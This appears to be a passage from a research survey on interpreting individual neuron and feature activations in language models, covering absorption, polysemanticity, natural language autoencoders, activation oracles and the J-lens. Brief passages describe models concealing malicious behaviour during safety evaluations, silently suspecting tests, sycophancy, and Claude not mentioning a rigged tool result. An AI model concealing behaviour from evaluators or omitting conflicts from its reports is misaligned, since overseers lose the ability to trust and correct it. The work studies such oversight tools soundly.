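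The detection scores also depend on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. The standard threshold is 1% of a unit's maximum activation. When Bağcı and colleagues raised it to 25%, the detection score for their subunits rose from 75.9 to 85.5, above every other method at that threshold. The units were the same, but the new score excludes their weaker activations, so it applies only if the user ignores those activations too.

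One of the paper's examples shows that a label with a good score can still be wrong about a single firing. A unit labeled "mathematical limits and infinity" had a detection score of 0.93. The passages that activate it include a formula with a limit, but also a line about Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles and another about someone named Simpson who ended up on the federal no-fly list. DUNE split this unit into 24 subunits. The six that have their own labels respond to wails of distress, sports statistics, measurements, program code, copyright notices and mathematical notation. The paper gives scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 for its three example units, which equal 9, 11 and 13 right answers out of 14. If each score is based on as few as 14 passages, the sample could easily miss unrelated text that also activates the unit, such as the line about the restaurant.

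### When a feature is silent on its own concept

A feature's label can also be right nearly every time the feature fires, even though the feature fails to fire on some inputs that the label covers. Chanin and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, using a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They trained probes to identify a word's first letter from a model's activations, then looked for learned features that do the same. Some features appeared to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short". A feature specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction also contained the information that the word starts with S. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

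Training a sparse autoencoder encourages this. Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **c** the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. To reproduce the model's activations on "short", the autoencoder needs **p** + **c**. If it uses a separate feature for each direction, each has an activation of 1, and the penalty on total activation is 2. If it instead gives the "short" feature the direction (**p** + **c**)/√2 and an activation of √2, the "starts with S" feature can have an activation of 0. The approximation is just as good, and the penalty is only about 1.41. Nothing changes on other words that start with S.

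The gaps occur where a general concept has a special case common enough to get its own feature. If an autoencoder has a feature for "poisons" and another for "arsenic", the first may not fire on arsenic because arsenic comes up so often. The label "arsenic" would then be correct but incomplete, because that feature would also supply the rest of the network with the information that a poison is present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing their size or sparsity wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

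Later work has reduced absorption. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) train Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first few features must approximate the activations alone, then a larger set that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full set. A general feature in the smallest set, such as one for words that start with S, has to cover "short" itself because that set has no specific feature for the word. These autoencoders show less absorption than ordinary ones, but their features scored 80.2 in Bağcı and colleagues' detection test, compared with 80.7 for a standard design. The improvement would hardly affect such a score anyway, because random passages seldom contain the few words on which a feature wrongly fails to fire. A list of common words that start with S would reveal those words, just as Huang and colleagues' list of weekdays showed that a neuron missed "Thursday".

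## How many unrelated things does one neuron respond to?

Some firings that don't fit a neuron's label are isolated accidents. Others belong to a second mode, meaning another kind of input for which the neuron fires regularly. If a neuron has a single mode and the label describes it well, the label should hold for a new firing too. If it has several, one short label normally covers the commonest and is wrong whenever the neuron fires for another. (A label written from the strongest firings may not even cover the commonest mode, since a rarer one can fire more strongly.)

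Much of the field has assumed that neurons typically have several modes. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that most neurons have only one that matters. Two researchers at Anthropic then published a similar-sounding result about a different quantity.

### The older view

Superposition is a reason to expect one neuron to respond to many unrelated things. If a network represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, each neuron takes part in many patterns, and the features they represent may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together.

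The best-known experiment on this problem is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). BERT is a language model whose final layer can summarise a sentence in 768 numbers. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it and, for one of the 768 units at a time, read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that activated unit 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and mostly described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions would have labelled the unit "song titles".

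Annotators didn't know whether the ten sentences they read were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 units but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so they were mostly not imagining the patterns. However, a unit averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 numbers. Training doesn't give a random direction any particular function, so a clear pattern among the top sentences is poor evidence that the network uses a unit for that pattern.

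Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences that lie furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the cluster that lies furthest out differs from one collection to the next.

The top activations from two collections often differed in strength as well. In 62% of comparisons, every top sentence from one collection activated the unit more strongly than any top sentence from the other. Some of the conflicting patterns therefore come from comparing strong activations with weaker ones.

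A few relations between a unit and a word did hold in all four collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. The words in these pairs were most often ones like "can", "is" and "are", which would make uninformative labels.

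BERT's 768 units belong to the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output, so they aren't neurons in this report's sense. The units that Bağcı and colleagues split in Gemma 3 weren't hidden neurons either, and one of them responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream, but not hidden neurons, to compress features in this way, partly because the stream needs compression more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the BERT result and the newer claims about neurons are both correct.

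Older evidence about hidden neurons includes the one Bricken and colleagues described, which responds to citations, dialogue, Korean and HTTP requests. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could find a common pattern in the images that activate a unit in an image network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its nine images have less in common and the choice is harder. Across 481 participants and two networks, people found a common pattern more reliably for directions that a second model had learned than for neurons, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The nine images came from the 150 that activated a neuron most, so weak activations can't fully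 explain the result.

### Cammarata's estimates

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread that evidence. He now thinks InceptionV1 has confusing neurons in its last layers because of flaws in its design. He retrained it with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%.

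Cammarata also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs short of neurons should combine unrelated things in the same neuron. The small versions instead had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a large version had several for particular kinds. A combination of dog neurons did seem to carry information about cars, but he found nothing later in the network that used that combination.

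The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes the researcher's view that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. This view has to explain why Olah and colleagues got no blend of cats and cars when they adjusted images to excite the neuron. If it is correct, "V shapes" would be a true label when the neuron fires for either a cat or a car, but "cat faces" would still be false for every car.

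For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. A neuron in many recent models can output large negative numbers as well as large positive ones, and each sign counts as one pole. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, gave these rough estimates:

| What the pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | 90% |
| Two related jobs | 7% |
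| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

The table has no row for poles that respond to two unrelated things, so any that exist must be among the few that nobody understands yet or among the offshoots. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which the range of things a neuron responds to grows during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

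He attaches several caveats to these numbers. The share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on the layer and on how weak an activation still counts. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The result can also depend on whether the cutoff is a percentile of a neuron's activations or a fraction of its maximum. Someone also has to decide what counts as one thing, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two.

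A measuring tool can also make a neuron seem to respond to unrelated things when it doesn't. One tool found "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only earlier text. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept one in the essay because early readers wanted a rough number.

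Responses to loosely related things matter more to someone applying a neuron's label than to someone studying what a network has learned. A neuron labelled "the Titanic" that also fires on a steam engine still counts as having one main subject, and the engine is a sensible extension of it, but the label is wrong for that activation. A broader label, such as "ships and steam technology", would fit both the ship and the engine but describe each less precisely.

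The share of poles that respond to one thing can also differ from the share of firings that come from them. Suppose 96 of 100 poles respond to one thing and each fire on one token in 10,000, while the other four are mixtures and each fire on one token in 100. Over 10,000 tokens, the 96 poles fire 96 times in total and the four mixtures fire 400 times, so about four in five firings come from the 4% of poles that no label fits. These rates are invented, but they are compatible with the 90% estimate.

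The same news report quotes two critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. That judgment is harsh on the image experiments but more accurate for the language-model percentages. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and the 90% could both be true, because someone can know what makes each neuron fire and still not know how millions of them produce an answer.

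### Grouping firings by circuit

People can disagree indefinitely about whether arsenic and sports cars are "one thing", because that is a judgment about meanings. Tigges and colleagues try to settle the question using the network's connections. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, which gives a small circuit. They then group similar circuits and call each group a mode.

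Suppose the "poisons" neuron fires on "arsenic" because earlier neurons for chemicals and murder trials drive it, and later neurons about death use its output. Suppose it also fires on "Viper" because earlier neurons for car brands drive it, and later neurons about engines use its output. These circuits have little in common, so the two firings belong to different modes. If the same later neurons used its output in both cases, we would have some reason to think the network treats the two alike, even if that seems odd to a reader.

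Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. When several modes mattered, there were only a few, and the method could describe them. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

This is better evidence than a count of topics because it concerns what the network does with each firing. But a mode can dominate a neuron's total effect simply because its topic is common in the text. Suppose that in one corpus, 98% of the firings of their Colorado neuron are about Colorado and 2% are about tornadoes, its rare mode. In a second corpus, where tornadoes are 100 times as common and Colorado is no more common, the same neuron would fire 200 times for tornadoes for every 98 times it fired for Colorado, and the label "Colorado" would be wrong for about two firings in three.

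The groups also depend on how well researchers can trace a circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests groups of neurons like the ones that illustrate Cammarata's essay. It puts questions in ordinary language to language models from three families and tries every subset of the neurons that such a demonstration would report. Often more than one subset was enough to produce the answer. Alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

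The same work compares two ways to remove a neuron's influence: setting its activation to zero and replacing it with a value from another input. In one experiment, the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. The study doesn't test Goodfire's modes, but it suggests that researchers should check whether the modes stay the same under a different tracing method, particularly on inputs where the model is uncertain.

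### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap started from a neuron's output instead of from the texts that make it fire. On an input x, a neuron with activation a(x) adds

a(x) · **w**

to the residual stream, where **w** is a list of numbers that training has fixed. The neuron can add more or less of **w**, or subtract it, but it can't add anything else. For this reason Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. (A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.)

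They interpreted these outputs with the J-lens, a method that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

The figure of about 1% is the share of firings in which a neuron signals two unrelated things at once, not the share in which its label is wrong. Suppose the 400 mistaken firings of the "poisons" neuron are all on the names of sports cars, and 10 of its 600 correct firings also signal a car. The neuron signals two unrelated things at once in 10 of 1,000 firings, or 1%, but its label is wrong in 400, or 40%. If a neuron has k modes that never coincide, it never signals two things at once, but a label for its most common mode could be right for as little as 1/k of its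 firings.

The "John" neuron promotes that name for both the Gospel writer and the password-cracking program. It has one meaning if we judge it by what it adds to the output, but at least two if we judge it by what makes it fire, since scripture and password cracking share only the name. A label such as "promotes the name John" would be true of both firings, but someone who wants to know whether a conversation is about hacking would learn almost nothing from it. A label based on the Gospel prompts would mislead them.

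Although **w** is fixed, its effect may depend on how strongly it is added and which other neurons are active. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that pushes a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated one. These results show that doubling a vector can change what a model does, but Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so ordinary neurons may not. A description of **w** based on one strength, or on cases where other neurons are silent, therefore needs checking at other strengths and with other neurons active.

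### Which texts the counts come from

A researcher can find only the modes that occur in the chosen texts. If a mode accounts for one firing in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 firings has less than a 10% chance of including an example. If the mode occurs only in kinds of text the corpus lacks, a larger sample from the same corpus won't include it.

testingthewaters made this objection to Goodfire's work on November 14, 2026, in a post that otherwise praises it, and asked which prompts and documents the results come from. The post lists kinds of text on which the methods should be tried:

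- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens, which set off strange behaviour
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training

A safety monitor has to handle several kinds of text. An undiscovered mode would do the most harm in jailbreaks, where someone is trying to produce unusual behaviour. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that moving from Quora to novels was enough to change a unit's apparent meaning, though they studied units in the residual stream. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for the modes of Goodfire's neurons. The experiment would be simple. Researchers could find a neuron's modes on one collection of texts and count how many of its activations on another fit none of them.

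In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which tokens each expert's neurons process. inneratom-ai, whose measurements of 23 models appeared in the previous section, found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, a standard clustering program grouped the same tokens without the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore comes from sorting the tokens.

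This is less of a problem for someone using a label on the same model, because the router also sorts tokens in ordinary use. But a dense model has no router, so its neurons may not be as clean. This may also not apply to the model Goodfire tested, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both kinds of model, and his 90% estimate is for a dense one. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that estimate but hasn't published it.

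### A label for each mode

If one label can't describe all of a neuron's modes, researchers can write several. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this with language-model agents. It starts with the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, drawn from a million chatbot conversations and a large collection of web pages. One agent writes a long description that includes every plausible cause of the activations. Another splits the description into single conditions, and a clustering step groups those that mean nearly the same thing. One neuron had separate groups for causal contexts and for the use of prepositions. Each group gets its own label, which another agent rewrites about five times based on how well earlier versions predicted the real activations.

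| Model | Modes per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |

The ranges cover four layers of each model, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 everywhere. Both versions have the same number of labels, so this comparison measures the benefit of rewriting, not of splitting.

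The difference between more than two modes per neuron in Qwen3-4B and one main job for 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B probably has more to do with the way of counting than with model size. Liu and colleagues cluster the conditions in a written description, so a neuron for Trump could get one mode for the man and another for the hats, where Cammarata would see one job with an offshoot. Unlike Goodfire's method, theirs doesn't test whether the network treats the groups differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the modes may depend on the quality and variety of the passages. Their counts come from general text, so a mode that appears only in specialised text could be missing here too.

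If a neuron has two correct labels, "poisons" and "sports cars", a user can say that one or the other probably applies to a new firing. This is more often true than "poisons" alone, but less useful. The activation is a single number, so it seldom shows which label is right unless the neuron reliably fires more strongly for one of them. A user can read the text and see that it is a car review, but then the neuron has added little. testingthewaters proposes a similar test for any explanation, which is whether it is more informative than reading the prompt. To pass that test for a neuron with two labels, a method has to use something else inside the network, such as the earlier neurons that drove this particular firing.

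## Can the meaning of one activation be read directly?

When the "poisons" neuron fires on "Viper", the network computes the activation from other numbers on the same input, then uses it to compute more. Researchers can study a single firing by tracing what caused the activation, changing it and watching the output, or training another model to describe the network's state in words. Each method gives evidence about one input, but the ones that produce words depend on training over many inputs, as labels do.

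### Changing one activation

The most direct test is an intervention, in which researchers rerun the network on the same input, set the neuron's activation to another value and let the later layers compute from there. Let y(a) be how strongly the network favours some next word when the neuron's activation is a and everything before it is unchanged. Setting the activation to 0 measures y(a) − y(0), and replacing it with a′, the neuron's activation on some other text, measures y(a) − y(a′).

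Suppose the network was about to write "engine" after "Viper" and becomes much less likely to do so when we turn the neuron off. Then the firing contributed to that prediction on this input, and we can know this without data from other inputs. If nothing changes, we learn less, because the network may not have used the firing, or other neurons may carry the same information. That redundancy could be why swapping a single neuron never changed an answer in Huang and colleagues' tests. The replacement value also matters, because zeroing and swapping the same neurons can give conflicting results.

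Even a large effect doesn't confirm the label, because it shows that the firing mattered but not what it meant. To test the meaning, researchers need to use it to predict the result of a specific change, then make that change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a learned feature labelled "Texas" before answering "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had been relying on some other record of the state, we would expect it to keep answering "Austin".

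Researchers can also change the text. If the neuron fires just as strongly when "Viper" becomes "Corvette", the snake can't be the reason. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used such edits to explain whole responses. In 26 of 30 responses about a short piece of code, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", although they don't set a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names were therefore a cause of the error in this prompt, though similar errors elsewhere may have other causes.

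### Tracing causes and effects

Attribution divides the credit for a result among the activations that led to it. This is easy to calculate for a neuron's immediate inputs, because each one contributes its value times its weight. Suppose the total for the "poisons" neuron on "Viper" is 5.0, of which 3.8 comes from inputs that respond to car brands and 0.2 from inputs that respond to snakes. The neuron then fired mostly because of the car-brand inputs, so its label is wrong for this activation.

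When several layers separate the neuron from the output, researchers usually estimate the shares with gradients. The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly, and a × ∂y/∂a estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. The estimate is exact if the rate is constant, but it can be far off otherwise. For example, when the network already gives one next word a probability near 1, a slightly stronger activation barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero even if switching the neuron off would change the prediction.

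An attribution graph combines many such estimates for one prompt. Its nodes are learned features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer. For the Dallas question, the graph showed a possible path from "Texas" to "Austin", which the intervention then tested. Goodfire's grouping of firings into modes also relies on tracing circuits.

The graph describes a replacement model, which researchers train to imitate Claude using parts they can inspect. Šekrst and Geld point out that two models can produce the same outputs by different internal steps, so a graph of one may be wrong about the other. The intervention is better evidence because Claude itself produced the answer "Sacramento".

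The features in a graph also have labels, which researchers fitted on many inputs. A graph can therefore show the correct connections between features whose labels are wrong. If the input features labelled "car brands" in the example respond to any capitalised product name, the trace doesn't show that cars made the neuron fire.

It isn't always obvious which activation to trace, either. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) follows an intervention's influence through a model's written reasoning. Question tokens and filler tokens had higher attribution than meaningful words in the response. Someone who examines only the activations on "arsenic" could miss much of what determines the answer.

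### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which introduces a method for describing an activation without any tracing. The method trains two language models together. The verbalizer turns a model's internal state into text, and the reconstructor must recover the state from that text alone.

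The state in question is the residual stream at one token in one layer, a long list of numbers, **h**. A description of **h** is evidence about what the model represents at that token, and only indirectly about why one neuron fired there. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert **h** where its prompt would normally have a word, and it writes four or five short passages, z. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that **h** came from. It reads z and outputs an estimate R(z). Training reduces the average of

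‖**h** − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original list and the estimate. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average list. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, this objective doesn't require the text z to be true or even readable. The text is readable because both halves of the autoencoder first learn from Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those guesses.

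A false detail is not penalized if it does not affect the reconstruction. A true and informative statement can also go unrewarded. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show this with a small example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Suppose **h** points up, down, left or right equally often, and the text correctly narrows this to left or right. The two remaining directions average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single estimate is no closer on average than it would be without the text.

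The invention rates are high:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% for themes, 28% for named entities, 24% for details |
| Four that Anthropic released for open models | 0.75–0.80 | 7–24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, started on false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second row comes from Lek and colleagues, who counted a claim as true only if the source text supports it. The other rows come from *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), which quotes Anthropic's figures for Opus and measures the rest with a more lenient judge. The rows aren't strictly comparable, but the last two differ only in the starting guesses. When Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every guess false, the finished autoencoder recovered the activations almost as well as the normal one,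 although nearly everything it wrote was wrong.

One explanation is that most of the text isn't needed. Even when Claude was supposed to invent everything, it almost always quoted the passage's last words correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, and it still reached 0.67. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the claims, though Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence.

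The descriptions contain information about the particular input. From a description alone, a judge in Lek and colleagues' tests picked the true continuation of a passage out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source sentence gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone with the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly mentions a real name but offers Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could learn the subject of the sentence from this description but would be misled about the name.

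Better training may reduce the invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for verifiably true claims and a penalty for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training improved accuracy substantially. Doing it throughout training also reduced false claims, but mostly because the text became vague.

All these rates are for claims about the input, which a user can check by reading the input. The more interesting claims are about what the model is thinking, and nobody has known answers to check those against. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to look for conversations in which Claude suspected a test without mentioning it. Their method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. A description can identify the subject of a conversation and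 still be wrong about how the model views its own situation.

### How Anthropic checked its readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and checking important findings with other methods. Their checks on single inputs are more informative than the average error rates.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the residual stream at that token. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. The edited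 text contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely.

Another test avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, then made the corresponding change to the activation. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit replaced only the words about reward. This is good evidence that the state influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld argue that the state could still be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about reward, because both would respond to the edit in the same way.

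In a third case, the user asked Claude to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude was relying on an answer it had worked out in advance. An attribution graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem, and that they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The graph supports a claim about this one conversation, which an average accuracy figure couldn't do.

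### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) take residual-stream lists from one or more tokens and insert them into the oracle's prompt, next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" To insert each list, they scale it and add it to the oracle's own residual stream at a placeholder token, after the second layer. They train the oracle on about a million examples. The examples are questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the chosen tokens.

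An oracle can answer correctly by recovering the surrounding text from the activations and using that, without detecting anything hidden. To rule this out, researchers test oracles on information that the text doesn't contain. In one test, they trained models to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another, the input contained only a fictional person's name, and the oracle had to supply facts that the model had learned about that person. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The correct answers draw on information inside the model, but most answers were wrong, and the oracle doesn't flag uncertain ones.

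A user can estimate how uncertain an oracle's answer is by asking the same question repeatedly. On a secret-word test in Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues' *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), 46.6% of single answers were right. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only answers that appeared at least eight times, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions produced one. The 94.3% is an average over one kind of test, and an oracle can repeat the same mistake ten times on another kind of input.

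The wording of the question also affects an oracle's results. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, rewording a question changed scores by as much as 10%. A question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether an activation is about poison can produce a plausible explanation involving poison, whereas an autoencoder gets no such hint. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, such an oracle was right only half the time, even though its internal score for "Yes" was higher for the sycophantic case than for the honest one in 83% of pairs.

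Users have trouble learning more from either method than from the conversation itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They knew the right answers because they had made the edits. Access to an oracle, an autoencoder or labelled learned features didn't improve the agent's predictions for either of two models, and two other agents gave the same result. The autoencoder's text often mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but it explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. So these methods fail a version of testingthewaters' test of whether an explanation is more informative than the prompt. They do better when the conversation doesn't contain the answer, as with the secret words.

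### The J-lens

Anthropic's J-lens, published in July 2026, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues start from the Jacobian, a table of numbers that gives the change in each entry of the final residual stream for a small change in each entry of an earlier one. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**_ℓ,

over 1,000 prompts, the token positions in each prompt, and every position from that token onward. To read a new activation, they multiply it by this fixed table and then apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

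The J-lens thus combines individual and group information, because it reads an activation from one token on one input using a table averaged over many inputs. Gurnee and colleagues average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with its use of the concept in that prompt, and they want only the tendency. The reading therefore shows which words the activation would make more likely across typical contexts, but the activation's effect in this context may differ.

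Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "poison" by 2 in 90% of contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other 10%, perhaps because the model is avoiding the word there. The average effect is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so the lens links the direction with "poison" in every context and gets the sign wrong in 10% of them. A larger sample of prompts would make the average more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Computing the Jacobian on the specific prompt would reveal the error, but the result would also reflect everything else about that prompt.

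Unlike methods that write sentences, the lens can't produce a fluent paragraph with invented details, such as a king or a stage name's owner, and it gives the same list every time for the same activation. But no grammar connects the words in the list, so "poison" near the top could mean that the model has detected a poisoning, is avoiding the topic or is about to use the word as a metaphor. The basic lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues describe its readings as noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

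The researchers check readings by changing the activation. One method measures how strongly an activation points towards each of two words' directions, then swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the lens shows "Texas" and the reading is right, swapping Texas and California should change later answers accordingly. In safety evaluations, the lens sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed, so the words identified something that affected what the model did. Anthropic invited outsiders, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, to comment on the work, and one commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model.

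### When two methods agree

If an autoencoder and an oracle both connect an activation with poison, the second result adds less evidence the more likely the two are to make the same mistakes. Both usually start as copies of the model under study, and researchers may train them on similar text. If "arsenic" appears mostly in murder stories in that text, both may describe a murder when the model is reading a geology report.

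Suppose the model is representing poison in one case in ten, and each of the two methods reports poison in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. The odds before any reading are 1 to 9. One positive report multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, which gives a probability of 47%. If the two methods err independently, a second positive report multiplies the odds by 8 again, and the probability rises to 88%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 47%. Real pairs of methods fall somewhere in between, and their agreement on one input doesn't show how much their errors overlap.

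Dingeto found a clear case of shared error using artificial stories in which every fact is known. A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together developed private codes, in which false wording still helped the reconstructor recover the activation. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. A second reading method can therefore be a useful check if it didn't learn from the first one's output.

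An intervention is usually a better check because its result doesn't depend on how the reading method was trained. The result comes from the model under study, which has no access to the description. Anthropic's couplet test is only partly independent of the reading method, because the reconstructor created the change that the researchers added. Replacing "arsenic" with "sugar" in the text, or switching off the neuron, involves no reading method. If the description mentions poison, and the neuron stops activating when only the poison is removed from the text, the two results support each other much more than two descriptions would.

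### The cost of one reading

Cost determines whether a method can examine every input or only a few.

| Method | What one reading takes |
|---|---|
| Neuron's label | Nothing beyond running the model |
| J-lens | A multiplication by a stored table, then a score for each vocabulary token |
| Switching off a neuron | Another run of the model from that layer on |
| Activation oracle | A run of a second language model for each question |
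| Natural language autoencoder | About 500 tokens of generated text for each activation |
| Attribution graph | A trained replacement model and a lot of human work on each prompt |

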